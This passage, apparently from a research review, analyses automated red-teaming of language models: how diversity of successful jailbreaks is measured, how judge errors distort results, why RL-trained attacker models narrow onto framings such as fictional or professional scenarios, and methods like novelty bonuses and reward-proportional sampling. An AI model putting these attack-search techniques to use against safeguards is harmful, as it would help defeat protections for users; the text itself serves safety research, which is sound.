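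−0.93 log₂ 0.93 − 7 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 = 0.56 bits

An even spread over eight kinds would give 3 bits. The table compares this search with three others of the same size. Its last column gives the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will be of a new kind.

| 100 successes | Kinds covered | Entropy (bits) | Gini–Simpson index | Chance that the next is new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93 of one kind, seven others once each | 8 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 7% |
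| 12 or 13 of each of eight kinds | 8 | 3.00 | 0.87 | 0% |
| 25 of each of four kinds | 4 | 2.00 | 0.75 | 0% |
| All of one kind | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The search in the top row has higher coverage than the one with four kinds, but lower entropy and a lower Gini–Simpson index. Which search is better depends on what the developer wants. Eight kinds are better than four for a list of weaknesses to investigate, even if some appear only once. But 25 examples of each of four kinds are probably more useful for training a defender than 93 near-repeats and seven single examples.

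### Estimating what remains

The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If we treat each of the 100 successes in turn as the last one found, only the seven whose kinds appear once would have been new, so a new success should be of a new kind about 7 times in 100.

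The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a separate kind of attack. If every difference in wording counted as a new kind, all 100 successes could be unique and the estimate would be 100%. Grouping the seven rare attacks under "other" would leave no kind that appears just once, so the estimate would be zero. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes the same problem in a different setting, where treating paraphrases as separate items inflates the estimate.

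*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought this method to software testing from ecology, where researchers use it to estimate how many species they have yet to see. Böhme studied fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of altered inputs to try to make it crash. Each path an input takes through the code counts as a species.

One fuzzer ran for a week on a widely used program for reading images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. Dividing 447 by the number of inputs gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would find a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. The fuzzer's display showed the time since its last discovery, which was a poor guide because it could change by a factor of thousands within minutes.

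Böhme also estimated the total number of paths the fuzzer could ever find. With *S* paths found so far, *f₁* seen once and *f₂* seen twice, the estimate for a large sample is

*S* + *f₁*² / (2*f₂*)

By this formula, the fuzzer had found 78% of its paths after 12 hours and 98% after 24. The 24-hour estimate implied that about 100 paths were left, but the fuzzer found about 300 more during the rest of the week.

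The formulas assume that a searcher chooses inputs the same way throughout, but this fuzzer used its discoveries to choose later inputs. In a related test, Böhme predicted that the share of program statements reached would rise from 70.5% to 71.7% between the tenth and fifteenth minutes, but it rose to 83.3%. An attacker that learns from its successes could make a similar jump in coverage or narrow its search, and the estimate can't predict either.

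### Whose next discovery?

The 7% in the example is the chance that the *same attacker*, working in the same way, will find something new. Similarly, Böhme points out that the statistical claims about a fuzzer apply only to inputs it can generate. They give no information about weaknesses it would never reach.

This can make a fixated search look finished. An attacker that returns to the same idea every time finds no kinds that appear only once, so its Good–Turing estimate is zero (last row of the table), the same as for a search that has found everything. If training narrows an attacker, the estimate will fall even though the target is no safer. Similarly, the chess players who missed the shorter win had looked again and seen nothing new.

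Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, show that the estimate's meaning depends on where the observations come from. Observations from a fuzzer give an estimate of how often the fuzzer will find a new defect, while observations from a representative group of users give an estimate of how often users will encounter one. A red team's successes come from attackers, so neither an estimate based on those successes nor one based on ordinary users describes what a different attacker would find.

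The estimate, which they call a conservative upper bound, is an upper bound only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 observations, the average estimate was 29% and the average true chance was 28%. The estimate was at least as high as the true chance in only 53% of samples.

A developer who keeps testing until the estimate looks low enough also risks stopping when the estimate is low only by luck. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, devised an upper bound on the chance of a new kind of failure that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 categories. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify, with 95% confidence, that this chance was below 10%. The test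 sessions must come from the same mix of tasks that users will bring, or differ from it in a known way, which rules out sessions from an attacker that explores freely.

### How coverage grows

Plotting coverage against the number of attempts can show when a search has stopped finding anything new, which a single total can hide. Xie, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors*, did this with inputs meant to expose bugs in programs written for coding competitions. A coding agent built one set of inputs for each problem, and an ordinary program generated another at random.

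On 24 problems with known faulty programs, the first random input caught more of those programs than the agent's first input did. The first input accounted for 65% of everything the random set eventually caught, compared with 32% for the agent's set. From the sixth input on, however, each additional random input caught only another 0.4% of the faulty programs, while each additional agent input caught another 2.6%. With 20 inputs, the agent's sets caught 84% of the faulty programs, more than the random sets did, so a comparison based on one input would have favored the method that catches fewer with 20.

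The early advantage of random inputs didn't appear in a newer collection of 63 faulty programs. A single input from the agent exposed 22% of them on average, compared with 17.5% for a random input. With 50 inputs, the agent exposed 95% and random testing 45%. The collection included only programs that at least one of the compared methods had exposed, so the agent may have missed more than 5% of all bugs. The researchers attribute the agent's later gains to more varied inputs, but they didn't test this by varying diversity on its own.

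Pooling separate answers also helped. In a related test, one response from a model, without tools or revision, caught 66.5% of the faulty programs. Mixing inputs from four such responses, while keeping the total at 50 inputs, raised this to 79%. An agent using the same model caught 90%, although its lead over the mixture could be due to chance.

### Variety in the wrong direction

A full archive shows only that the search filled the cells someone defined. In *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, Yadav (2026) had a model read the rules for an airline's customer-service agent and generate 90 test scenarios. The scenarios covered all 30 requirements the model had extracted, with an ordinary, an unusual, and an awkward but harmless case for each. Yadav then planted seven defects in the agent, one at a time, and counted each as detected if the pass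 rate fell clearly and by more than 10 percentage points.

The suite detected one of the seven defects, and 50 handwritten tasks detected none. One of the missed defects was the deletion of a rule about cancelling within 24 hours. The grid was complete, but no scenario tested that rule because it was missing from the list of requirements used to build the grid.

Averaging across all scenarios hid other failures. A defect can directly lower the overall pass rate by at most *b*/*N*, where *N* is the number of scenarios and *b* is the number that involve the defective part and passed before. When Yadav removed the agent's tool for cancelling reservations, this limit was 8/90, or about 9 points, so the defect could not reach the threshold on its own. All eight scenarios failed, which lowered the pass rate by 67 points among the 12 scenarios that involved the tool. Scoring the affected cells separately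 therefore made the failure obvious.

Yadav compared suites of 30 scenarios to test whether variety itself helped. Suites of ordinary cases detected none of the seven defects. Mixed suites detected one defect, which made the agent transfer every customer to a human, in 5 of 20 random draws. They almost never detected the other six. Unusual and awkward requests are the most likely to involve a transfer, so this kind of variety was related to the defect that the mixed suites detected. Adding more customer personalities did not consistently help.

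This study is small, and Yadav chose the comparisons of variety after seeing the main results, but it is a useful warning against treating variety as a single quantity. For example, a red team could double the number of personas its attacker plays and learn nothing about a weakness that doesn't depend on who is asking.

### Errors by the judge

Most of these measures count successes, so they depend on the judge being right about which attempts succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked language-model judges against 6,442 human-verified examples and found that on average they did only slightly better than chance. The judges overstated attack success, and some popular attack methods owed much of their apparent strength to answers the judge wrongly counted as harmful. An attacker that makes many attempts and keeps the best-scoring one is especially likely to benefit from such mistakes.

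Judges can also miss real failures. In a human check of 270 answers, *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) found that the judge had missed 26 harmful ones and wrongly flagged 10, so the true success rate was higher than the reported one. The missed cases involved subtler harms, and a judge that recognises only familiar failures will make a varied search look narrow.

False alarms distort measures of breadth much more than they distort the success rate. Suppose the attacker in the example made 1,000 attempts, and its seven rare successes were all mistakes by the judge. Removing them lowers the success rate only from 10% to 9.3%, but coverage falls from eight kinds to one, and both the entropy and the Good–Turing estimate fall to zero. The judge could create all of this apparent variety by misclassifying just 7 of 907 failed attempts, or less than 1%.

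Attack Diversity Retention is less exposed to judge errors because it uses all valid attacks, not just successful ones. But if the judge's verdicts also serve as rewards during training, its mistakes can still change which attacks the attacker learns to write. Tava used a single judge and didn't check its decisions by hand, so some of the patterns that became dominant may have been scored as successful by mistake.

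Automatic checks can be wrong too. Xie and colleagues initially counted 729 competition programs that one agent had repeatably made crash or give wrong answers. They withdrew 125 of these after finding that their own reference answers were wrong, and another 15 because of rounding. Across all five agents, they discarded 1,094 programs that had failed only on inputs the competition didn't allow, and ended up with 906 confirmed faulty ones. In Yadav's study, a language model reading the conversations detected the agent that transferred everyone, but an automatic check of the final database barely did, because in some scenarios doing nothing also left the database in the correct state.

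It makes sense to check rare successes by hand first, since one mistake there can add a whole category. But checking only successes won't reveal failures that the judge missed. Li and colleagues require every true failure to have some chance of a human check, and adjust their bound for the judge's errors. In their coding-agent test, one version of this method reached the same guarantee with 896 human labels instead of 3,045, but it needed 8,943 sessions instead of 3,045.

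## Why do attackers trained by reinforcement learning narrow?

An early attempt to train a language model as an attacker made it repetitive. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used Gopher, a large DeepMind model, to write questions that might draw offensive replies from a chatbot built on the same model. Without further training, 3.7% of half a million questions succeeded. After reinforcement learning, more than 40% did, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible".

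Perez and colleagues had anticipated this problem and added a penalty for moving too far from the probabilities the attacker started with. They tried three strengths, and the repetitive attacker had the weakest penalty. With the strongest, the attacker's questions were about as varied and as successful as questions people had written to provoke chatbots. So a stronger penalty preserved variety but lowered the success rate.

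### How a success changes the attacker

Several recent attackers learn through group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The attacker writes a group of attacks for the same goal, 16 in Tava's experiments. The judge's verdict gives each attack a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure. The program then calculates each attack's advantage, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

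advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

If one attack in 16 succeeds, the mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.242. The success gets (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242, or about +3.87, and each failure gets about −0.26. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) shows that if a share *p* of the group succeeds, the formula simplifies to √((1 − *p*)/*p*) for each success and −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for each failure.

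| Successes out of 16 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training makes an attack's text more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if negative, and the effect grows with the size of the advantage. The only success in a group therefore counts almost four times as much as each success in a group with eight, which should help an attacker learn a new idea. If every attack in a group succeeds or every attack fails, the attacker learns nothing from that group.

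This calculation doesn't depend on whether the attacks differ from each other. Eight successful attacks each get +1, whether they use eight different ideas or are the same message with a few words changed.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about any reward of 0 or 1. A model that always repeats one success earns the same reward as one that produces every possible success. In theory, a penalty for moving away from the original model breaks this tie. The best model is then close to one that always succeeds and produces its successes in their original proportions.

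Dymetman argues that real models can't match this ideal exactly, and that training with a weak penalty therefore favours whichever model succeeds most often. In a toy example, one candidate model succeeds 93% of the time and keeps its successes in their original proportions. Another succeeds 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of cases. If the penalty is weak enough, training favours the repetitive model because it succeeds more often.

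### Why likely successes pull ahead

A reward that ignores variety allows an attacker either to narrow to a few ideas or to stay broad. Sampling is probably part of the reason attackers narrow, because training can only reinforce attacks that the attacker happens to write.

Suppose an attacker uses its most common idea in 30% of its attacks and a rarer idea in 2%, and both always work. In a group of 16 attacks, the common idea has a 99.7% chance of appearing at least once, but the rarer idea has only a 28% chance. When the rarer idea doesn't appear, it gets no reward, and the attacker becomes less likely to use it relative to the common one.

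Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, prove a general version of this for a simplified model of training. Successes that the original model was more likely to produce are also more likely to gain probability. They also prove that if training has found every success, each one gains in proportion to its original probability. They count this as a second cause of narrowing, but proportional gains don't change the ratio between successes. If the two ideas rise from 30% to 60% and from 2% to 4%, the first is still 15 times as common as the second. In this simplified model, the narrowing seems to come from the successes that training misses.

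Real training takes many small steps, and these can also shift the balance. According to *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model's output becomes more concentrated when the choices it already favours tend to have positive advantages. *ENVS* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer screens, adds that the effect compounds because each round of training samples from a model that the previous round narrowed.

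Rewarding successes seems to narrow a model more than penalising failures does. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), models trained only on text with positive or zero advantages lost the most variety, while those trained only on text with negative or zero advantages stayed varied. The models were solving mathematics problems, so the result may not carry over exactly to attackers.

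An attacker can become less varied without harming its search if it only stops writing attacks that never work. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) therefore uses the term "collapse" only when a model's *successes* concentrate on far fewer distinct kinds. That can hurt performance. Dymetman notes that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning often do better on a single try but solve fewer problems given many tries, sometimes fewer than the original model did.

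### Attackers that settled on one kind of story

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) trained attackers with GRPO and found that they settled on a narrow set of framings. One attacker almost always presented its request as part of a novel or thriller, whatever its goal.

The researchers tried two ways to keep the attacker's wording less predictable. They trained three otherwise identical attackers and sampled eight attacks from each for every test goal. The attacker with neither remedy succeeded 83.9% of the time, and its attacks had a mean embedding distance of 0.30. A bonus for unpredictable wording raised the distance to 0.34 but lowered the success rate to 73.4%, and a stronger bonus made the attacker incoherent. Rebalancing the training signal, the other remedy, barely changed either figure.

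Bullwinkel and colleagues also read samples of the attacks and found that the bonus had produced new settings, such as a documentary or a training course, but the attacker still wrapped each request in a harmless-looking fictional or professional scenario. They conclude that the reward favours any framing that works reliably and doesn't encourage the attacker to try other strategies. This fits the results, though they didn't test a reward for using different strategies. They also rewarded the attacker for following a fixed set of strategy instructions, which could explain some of the sameness.

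Tava tried to reproduce the narrowing without such instructions. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, and the defender was Phi-4-mini, which is even smaller. Each of the three runs had 24 updates to the attacker and 12 to the defender. By the end, the attacker retained 63%, 61% and 63% of the variety it had before training, a measure called diversity retention. During training, the share of test goals on which the first attack succeeded rose from 4% to 85% in one run and from zero to 58% and 77% in the others.

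The attacks were also more varied at first in two of the runs, where retention peaked at 1.41 and 1.66 within the first two updates. After eight of the twelve training cycles, none of the runs met Tava's criterion for narrowing. All three met it after the twelfth, so a shorter experiment could easily have missed the effect.

The successful strategies changed too. Fictional or hypothetical framing accounted for 14% of successes in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. Requests to transform the content into another format fell from 53% to 16%. By the last update, the share of fictional framing ranged from 32% in one run to 79% in another. The runs might have agreed more closely if one strategy were much better than the rest, although each run's attacker also faced a different defender by then.

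Tava measured retention on only 26 goals, one of which had too few valid attacks to compare. Tava decided to end training after seeing that all three runs had recently fallen below the threshold, which makes the final figures look more certain than they are. The attacks also grew longer, and among attacks of similar length, retention was 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, so the narrowing looks real but smaller.

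### With and without a changing defender

An attacker might narrow because its defender keeps learning to block its other attacks. Tava's second study tested this by training three attackers. The first faced a defender that never changed, the second faced one that was updated as before, and the third also faced an updated defender but learned at half the rate. The figures below come from testing all the attackers against the original defender.

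| | Defender updated | Defender frozen | Defender updated, attacker's learning rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 updates | 0.891 | 0.496 | 0.995 |
| Diversity retention after 24 updates | 0.552 | 0.519 | 0.705 |
| Successful attacks after 12 updates | 50% | 61% | 16% |
| Successful attacks after 24 updates | 84% | 67% | 53% |

The attacker with the frozen defender narrowed sooner, and the first two attackers ended up about equally narrow. So an attacker can narrow even when the defender doesn't change. Tava concludes that defender updates delayed narrowing by about six attacker updates.

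The evidence for a delay is weaker, because there was only one run of each kind. The first two runs had the same settings until after the second attacker update, yet their retention already differed by 0.16 at that point. The retention of 0.891 also looks unusually high, because the three earlier runs, which updated the defender in the same way, had retention of 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 after 12 updates. The frozen run is well below all of these, but the typical gap may be closer to 0.2 than 0.4.

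Much of the benefit the table shows for halving the learning rate comes from the attacker having learned less. After 12 updates, this attacker had kept nearly all its variety but succeeded only 16% of the time. When Tava compared the attackers at points where 50% to 60% of their attacks succeeded, average retention was 0.71 with the halved rate, 0.87 with the normal rate and an updated defender, and 0.64 with the frozen defender. Each average covers at most four points in training, so the ranking is rough.

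### Six possible causes

Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing: changes in the defender, some attacks being more successful to begin with, the way rewards reinforce successes, the selection of attacks for training, a few very large updates, and errors in measuring diversity. The frozen-defender run is strong evidence that changes in the defender were not the main cause. However, each defender update was small, so a defender that learned faster might have a larger effect.

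The easiest explanation to rule out is that the selection of training attacks caused the narrowing. Each update used at most 512 attacks, drawn at random from more than a thousand that carried a training signal. The selected attacks were as varied as the full set of valid attacks on the same goals, and the most common opening was at most slightly overrepresented in the selection.

Very large updates were not the only cause of narrowing, since the attacker with the halved learning rate had none and still lost almost 30% of its variety. But one such update may have made the attacker with the frozen defender narrow sooner, by pushing it into a narrow region from which it never recovered. That attacker was the first to narrow, and by one measure of distance from the original model, it reached 2,562 at its second update. The attackers stayed below 3 at most updates.

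Part of the decline comes from how it was measured. Adjusting for length raised final retention to 0.68 with the updated defender, 0.57 with the frozen defender and 0.84 with the halved learning rate. With the halved learning rate, the adjustment removes about half of the apparent narrowing. However, the shared four-word opening is a sign of narrowing that doesn't depend on embeddings. With the updated defender, the most common opening still appeared in at most 16% of training attacks in updates 7 to 11, before it took over.

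Attacks on different goals also became more alike. With the updated defender, the mean embedding distance between them fell from 0.232 to 0.136. The attacker had apparently learned one pattern that it could apply to almost any goal.

The two remaining explanations complement each other. One, which Tava calls the "success edge", is that some kinds of attack work better than others. Tava matched each new attack with the most similar attack on the same goal from the previous round. The new attack was 10 to 14 percentage points more likely to succeed if the earlier one had succeeded. From the seventh update on, attacks with the most common opening were also 5 to 16 points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Both patterns appeared even when the defender was frozen.

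It isn't clear where this edge comes from. The defender may have a particular weakness, or the judge may be more likely to count certain answers as harmful. An attacker that has practised one pattern may also have become better at it, in which case the edge would be partly a result of narrowing.

The last explanation is that rewards reinforce whichever attacks work better. If so, successful attacks, which training favours, should be less varied than attacks in general. Tava found this in all 72 updates of the three earlier runs. Early in those runs, the successes had between 73% and 87% of the variety of all valid attacks. Near the end this rose slightly, to between 80% and 92%, but the variety of all attacks had fallen by about a third. This suggests that the successes also became more alike, and that the attackers hadn't merely dropped ideas that never worked. The inference is rough, because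 the set of goals with enough successes to compare changed during training.

The advantages show how one pattern could come to dominate the attacks. With the updated defender, attacks with the most common opening had average advantages between +0.07 and +0.28 in updates 9 to 14. From update 17 their average was close to zero, but attacks without the opening averaged between −0.12 and −0.18 over the next few updates.

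This happens because GRPO compares each attack's reward with the mean for its group. Once most of the group uses the same opening, those attacks largely determine the mean. Late in training, attacks with the common opening succeeded 62% of the time and the others 52%. Any single success still had a positive advantage, but the average advantage of attacks with other openings was negative. Training therefore discouraged attacks that worked about half the time because others worked slightly more often.

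The evidence is incomplete because Tava didn't measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more probable. If updates did this, strategies overrepresented among successes in one round should have become more common in the next. The correlations between the two were only 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01 in the three earlier runs. They were higher in the second study (0.65, 0.49 and 0.30), but each comes from a single run. The strategy labels are also broad, so they could miss a shift towards a particular pattern within a family.

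The most direct test would be to change the reward and see whether the narrowing stops. Tava didn't do this, but Gai and colleagues did something similar with models that solve mathematics problems and number puzzles. They gave a larger reward for correct answers that the model had been less likely to produce, and modified the penalty for wrong ones. The models then solved more problems, both on a single try and over many tries, which supports the idea that the ordinary reward causes narrowing in reasoning models. Reward reinforcement is the best explanation so far for narrowing in attackers, but the evidence is circumstantial.

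### Habits that choose their own practice

This feedback loop resembles the water jar experiments, where people found it hard to drop a formula that had worked a few times. More practice generally made it harder to drop, and the attackers also narrowed over many updates. The loop also resembles the candle problem, where cash prizes seemed to strengthen the wrong habit.

Luchins chose the problems his participants practised on, and a different set would have taught them a different formula. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning practises on the attacks it writes itself, so a small early preference can determine most of its later experience. Training also stores the habit in the attacker's weights, so starting a new session doesn't remove it.

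It is less clear that these attackers were fixated in the sense of missing something they could have found. Late in training, attacks without the common opening still succeeded about half the time, but the dominant pattern worked better. By the end, all three attackers could reach every test goal. They were much like someone who keeps using a long formula because it is familiar and still gives the right answer.

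The water jar experiments dealt with this by adding an extinction problem, which the old formula couldn't solve. An equivalent test would make a defender reliably refuse the dominant kind of attack, then check whether the trained attacker finds other weaknesses as quickly as an untrained one. Updating the defender might have provided such a test, but Tava's updates were too weak. In the last four rounds, 57% to 65% of the attacker's training attacks still succeeded against the current defender, so training put little pressure on the attacker to try anything else.

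## How do novelty rewards and archives widen an attack search?

Rewarding an attacker only for success gives it no incentive to vary its attacks. Developers can widen the search by rewarding attacks for being new, by training the attacker to use each attack in proportion to its reward, or by keeping an archive that reserves places for different kinds of attack. Researchers had applied all three approaches to red-teaming by 2024, and later work has mostly refined or combined them.

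### A bonus for novelty

The simplest change adds a bonus to the reward:

reward = success + λ × (distance from earlier attacks)

The attacker writes an attack, the target answers and the judge scores the answer. A program then measures how different the attack is from a stored list of earlier ones, adds a bonus for that difference to the score, updates the attacker's weights and puts the attack on the list. The attacker therefore gets a smaller reward each time it repeats an idea.

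The weight λ is hard to choose. Suppose a familiar attack succeeds at a distance of 0.1 from earlier attacks, while an unfamiliar one fails at a distance of 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the success receives a reward of 1.05 and the failure 0.30. With λ = 2, both receive 1.2, so the reward no longer favors the attack that works.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, borrowed this idea from research on exploration, where programs earn rewards for reaching unfamiliar situations. They gave an attack one bonus for sharing few phrases with earlier attacks and another for having a different embedding from theirs. They also rewarded unpredictable text and, like Perez and colleagues, penalised the attacker for moving too far from the original model.

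Their attacker was the smallest version of GPT-2, with 137 million parameters. In one test, it added a few words to film reviews to make another copy of GPT-2 continue them offensively. The bonuses made its attacks much more varied and about as successful as without them. Against two models trained to follow instructions, the bonuses made attacks more varied and more successful. Hong and colleagues suggest that exploration helped more against these models because effective attacks were harder to find.

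Raising the sampling temperature to 2.0 increased variety, but by far less than the bonuses did. Rewarding unpredictable text alone slightly increased the distance between embeddings and had no effect on shared phrases. Rewarding the attacker for getting varied *answers* from the target also produced much less varied attacks than the bonuses did. However, the researchers measured variety in the same two ways that they rewarded it, so some of the gain from the bonuses shows only that the attacker learned what it was trained to do.

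They also tried the method on a chat version of Llama 2, which had given no toxic answers in its developer's test. The attacker found 196 prompts that the judge counted as successes. But the published examples are harmless questions with confused answers, including one in which the model denies that college football is a real activity. The judge put the probability that this answer was toxic at 51%, and it scored similarly odd answers as high as 94%. A search that rewards novelty can find new mistakes by the judge as easily as new weaknesses in the target.

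### Distance from which attacks?

Hong and colleagues compared each attack's embedding with those of all earlier attacks. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiveR-CT* that this lets an attacker repeat an unusual attack and keep earning a bonus for it.

Suppose an attack's novelty score is its average distance from all earlier attacks, and the attacker has written 99 similar attacks and one odd one, at a distance of 0.8 from the rest. A copy of the odd attack scores 0.79, because 99 of the 100 earlier attacks are still far away. Even after the odd attack has appeared 16 times, another copy scores 0.69. Zhao and colleagues averaged the distance over only the 16 nearest earlier attacks. Under their method, that copy would score zero, because the 16 nearest attacks would all be identical to it.

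They also trained their attacker to reach a chosen average score from the judge instead of maximising success, and training automatically put more weight on success whenever the average fell short. They argue that an attack scoring 0.96 isn't meaningfully better than one scoring 0.83, especially since a person might rank the two the other way round.

Attackers with similar success rates were grouped together to compare the methods fairly. Every attacker had the same number of training updates, and each row averages three runs. The last column is a Vendi score, calculated from embeddings of the successful attacks and rescaled so that it doesn't depend on how many there are.

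| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 88.5% | 0.010 |
| Hong and colleagues' method | 86.8% | 0.076 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 86.9% | 0.110 |
| Hong's method, less weight on success | 69.2% | 0.084 |
| Zhao's method, lower success target | 68.6% | 0.123 |
| Hong's method, least weight on success | 44.4% | 0.083 |
| Zhao's method, lowest success target | 48.5% | 0.128 |

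In this table, most of the gain in diversity came with little loss of success, although researchers often describe the two as a trade-off. Moving from plain reinforcement learning to Zhao's method made attacks eleven times as diverse and lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. Giving up another 38 points of success increased diversity by only 16%.

Because embeddings determined both the reward and this score, Zhao and colleagues also measured variety in other ways. When they went back to averaging over all earlier attacks, the average distance between embeddings, which was rewarded, rose from 0.391 to 0.411, but both measures of variety in wording, which were not rewarded, fell. Some of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

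Fixed reward weights caused more problems against harder targets. The success rate of Hong's method, which used them, dropped sharply against chat versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, presumably because novelty was easier to achieve than success. Zhao's method adjusted its weights and kept succeeding.

### Varied goals before varied attacks

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) separated an attack's goal from its method to keep attackers from varying only the subject of an attack.

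In their method, which they developed at OpenAI, a language model first writes a long list of goals or extracts them from existing attacks. For each goal it also writes a test of success, such as whether an answer includes a particular phrase. The attacker then gets several tries at the same goal and can see its earlier ones. Its reward is a product:

reward = success × similarity to an example × novelty × brevity

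The similarity factor applies only to the first try and keeps the attack close to an example written for its goal. Later tries instead use the novelty factor, which is based on 1 minus the similarity to the closest earlier try. Because the factors are multiplied, an original attack that fails gets almost no reward, whereas with an additive bonus it could get as much as a successful one. The reward also includes brevity because attackers had learned to look original by padding their messages with arbitrary text.

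Before measuring novelty, one version removes the part of each embedding that reflects the goal. The rest should mostly reflect style, so changing the subject no longer earns a reward.

The table shows the results of attacks meant to make GPT-4 Turbo give unsafe answers. Each trained attacker's row averages three training runs, with ten attempts at each goal.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
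|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted but not trained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Hong and colleagues' method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, trained on single tries | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, trained on repeated tries | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Repeated tries, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Varied goals seem to have helped, but the runs differed widely. The success rate of Hong's method had a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, so its place in the ranking is uncertain. The attackers trained on repeated tries also wrote five attacks for each training example, so they may have had more practice than those trained on single tries. Beutel and colleagues noticed that attacks from Hong's method looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their better diversity scores.

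The new attackers also mostly failed to follow their goals. Half of their reward for success came from a general test for unsafe text, which was easier to pass than the test for the specific goal. On the goal-specific tests, the attacker trained on single tries succeeded 15% of the time, and the attackers trained on repeated tries succeeded only 3% of the time. The attacks therefore lacked much of the variety in the list of goals.

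The method worked more as intended on prompt injection, where the attacker hides instructions in a web page or a tool's output. The goal-specific test was the only measure of success in this setting. The three trained attackers succeeded between 32% and 42% of the time, with diversity of 0.20 or 0.21, close to the untrained attacker's 0.23. The reward for new styles had less effect here: style diversity was 0.62 with it and 0.56 for the attacker trained on single tries, a gap well within the variation between runs.

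### Sampling in proportion to reward

If one attack has a reward of 0.9 and another has a reward of 0.8, an attacker that maximises its reward does best by always using the first. A sampler that chooses attacks in proportion to their reward would use the first 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53% of the time and the second 47% of the time, so it keeps both without measuring the distance between them.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, trained an attacker to sample this way with a method called GFlowNets. If *p*(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes attack *x*, and *R*(*x*) is the reward, training tries to minimise

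(log *Z* + log *p*(*x*) − log *R*(*x*))²

where *Z* is a learned estimate of the total reward of all possible attacks. The expression is zero when *p*(*x*) = *R*(*x*)/*Z*, which is exactly proportional sampling. If the attacker uses a successful attack more often than its reward justifies, training makes that attack *less* probable. Under GRPO, by contrast, a success never has a negative advantage, however common it has become.

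The attacker can also train on stored attacks that it no longer generates, so it can keep learning from a rare success.

Sampling attacks strictly in proportion to their reward would waste most attempts, because there are far more bad attacks than good ones. Suppose that, besides the two good attacks, there are 1,700 poor ones that earn 0.01 each. Their rewards total 17, so the sampler would use the good attacks only 9% of the time. Squaring every reward raises the good attacks' share to about 90%, still split 56 to 44 between them. But with a power of 100, the sampler would almost always choose the first attack, as a maximiser would.

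Lee and colleagues found it difficult to get this setting right, particularly because the reward also has to favour natural-sounding text. They therefore added a second stage, in which they collected the attacks that had met minimum standards for success and naturalness and trained the original model to imitate all of them equally. This stage took less than 5% of the total training time. They report that the resulting attacks were more varied and effective than those of earlier methods and often worked on targets the attacker had never faced.

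Zhao and colleagues object that the method depends on the 3,003 existing attacks used to prepare the attacker. A proportional sampler divides its attempts sensibly among the good attacks it has already encountered, but the reward doesn't direct it towards unfamiliar kinds. They describe this as a chicken-and-egg problem, because the sampler gets an attack's reward only after finding the attack.

### Removing rewards the attacker has already earned

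Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, found that the proportional sampler still concentrated on weaknesses that were easy to find. Their solution is to make those weaknesses stop paying:

1. The attacker searches as before, and a program saves its successful attacks.
2. The researchers train the target to refuse the attacks collected so far.
3. They reset the attacker to its original weights and clear the stored attacks it was practising on.
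4. The attacker searches again, now against the harder target.

After several rounds, a final attacker is trained to imitate the successful attacks from every round. This is closer to an extinction problem than Tava's weaker defender updates were, and resetting the attacker also removes habits stored in its weights.

Ordinary embedding distances made the earlier methods look varied even when most of their attacks sought the same few kinds of harm. Yun and colleagues therefore gave each attack a harm category and counted two attacks as different only if their categories differed. Averaging this difference over all pairs gives essentially the Gini–Simpson index. By this measure, their method found a much wider range of attacks than the others, and the range stopped growing after about five rounds.

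All the trained attackers had the same limit on the number of reward scores they could use, so the comparison between them was fair in that respect. Repeatedly training the target added 78 minutes, or roughly 6%, to about 22.5 hours of attacker training. The categories came from the same safety classifier that supplied the rewards, but the attacker received no reward for covering more of them.

### One attempt in an archive

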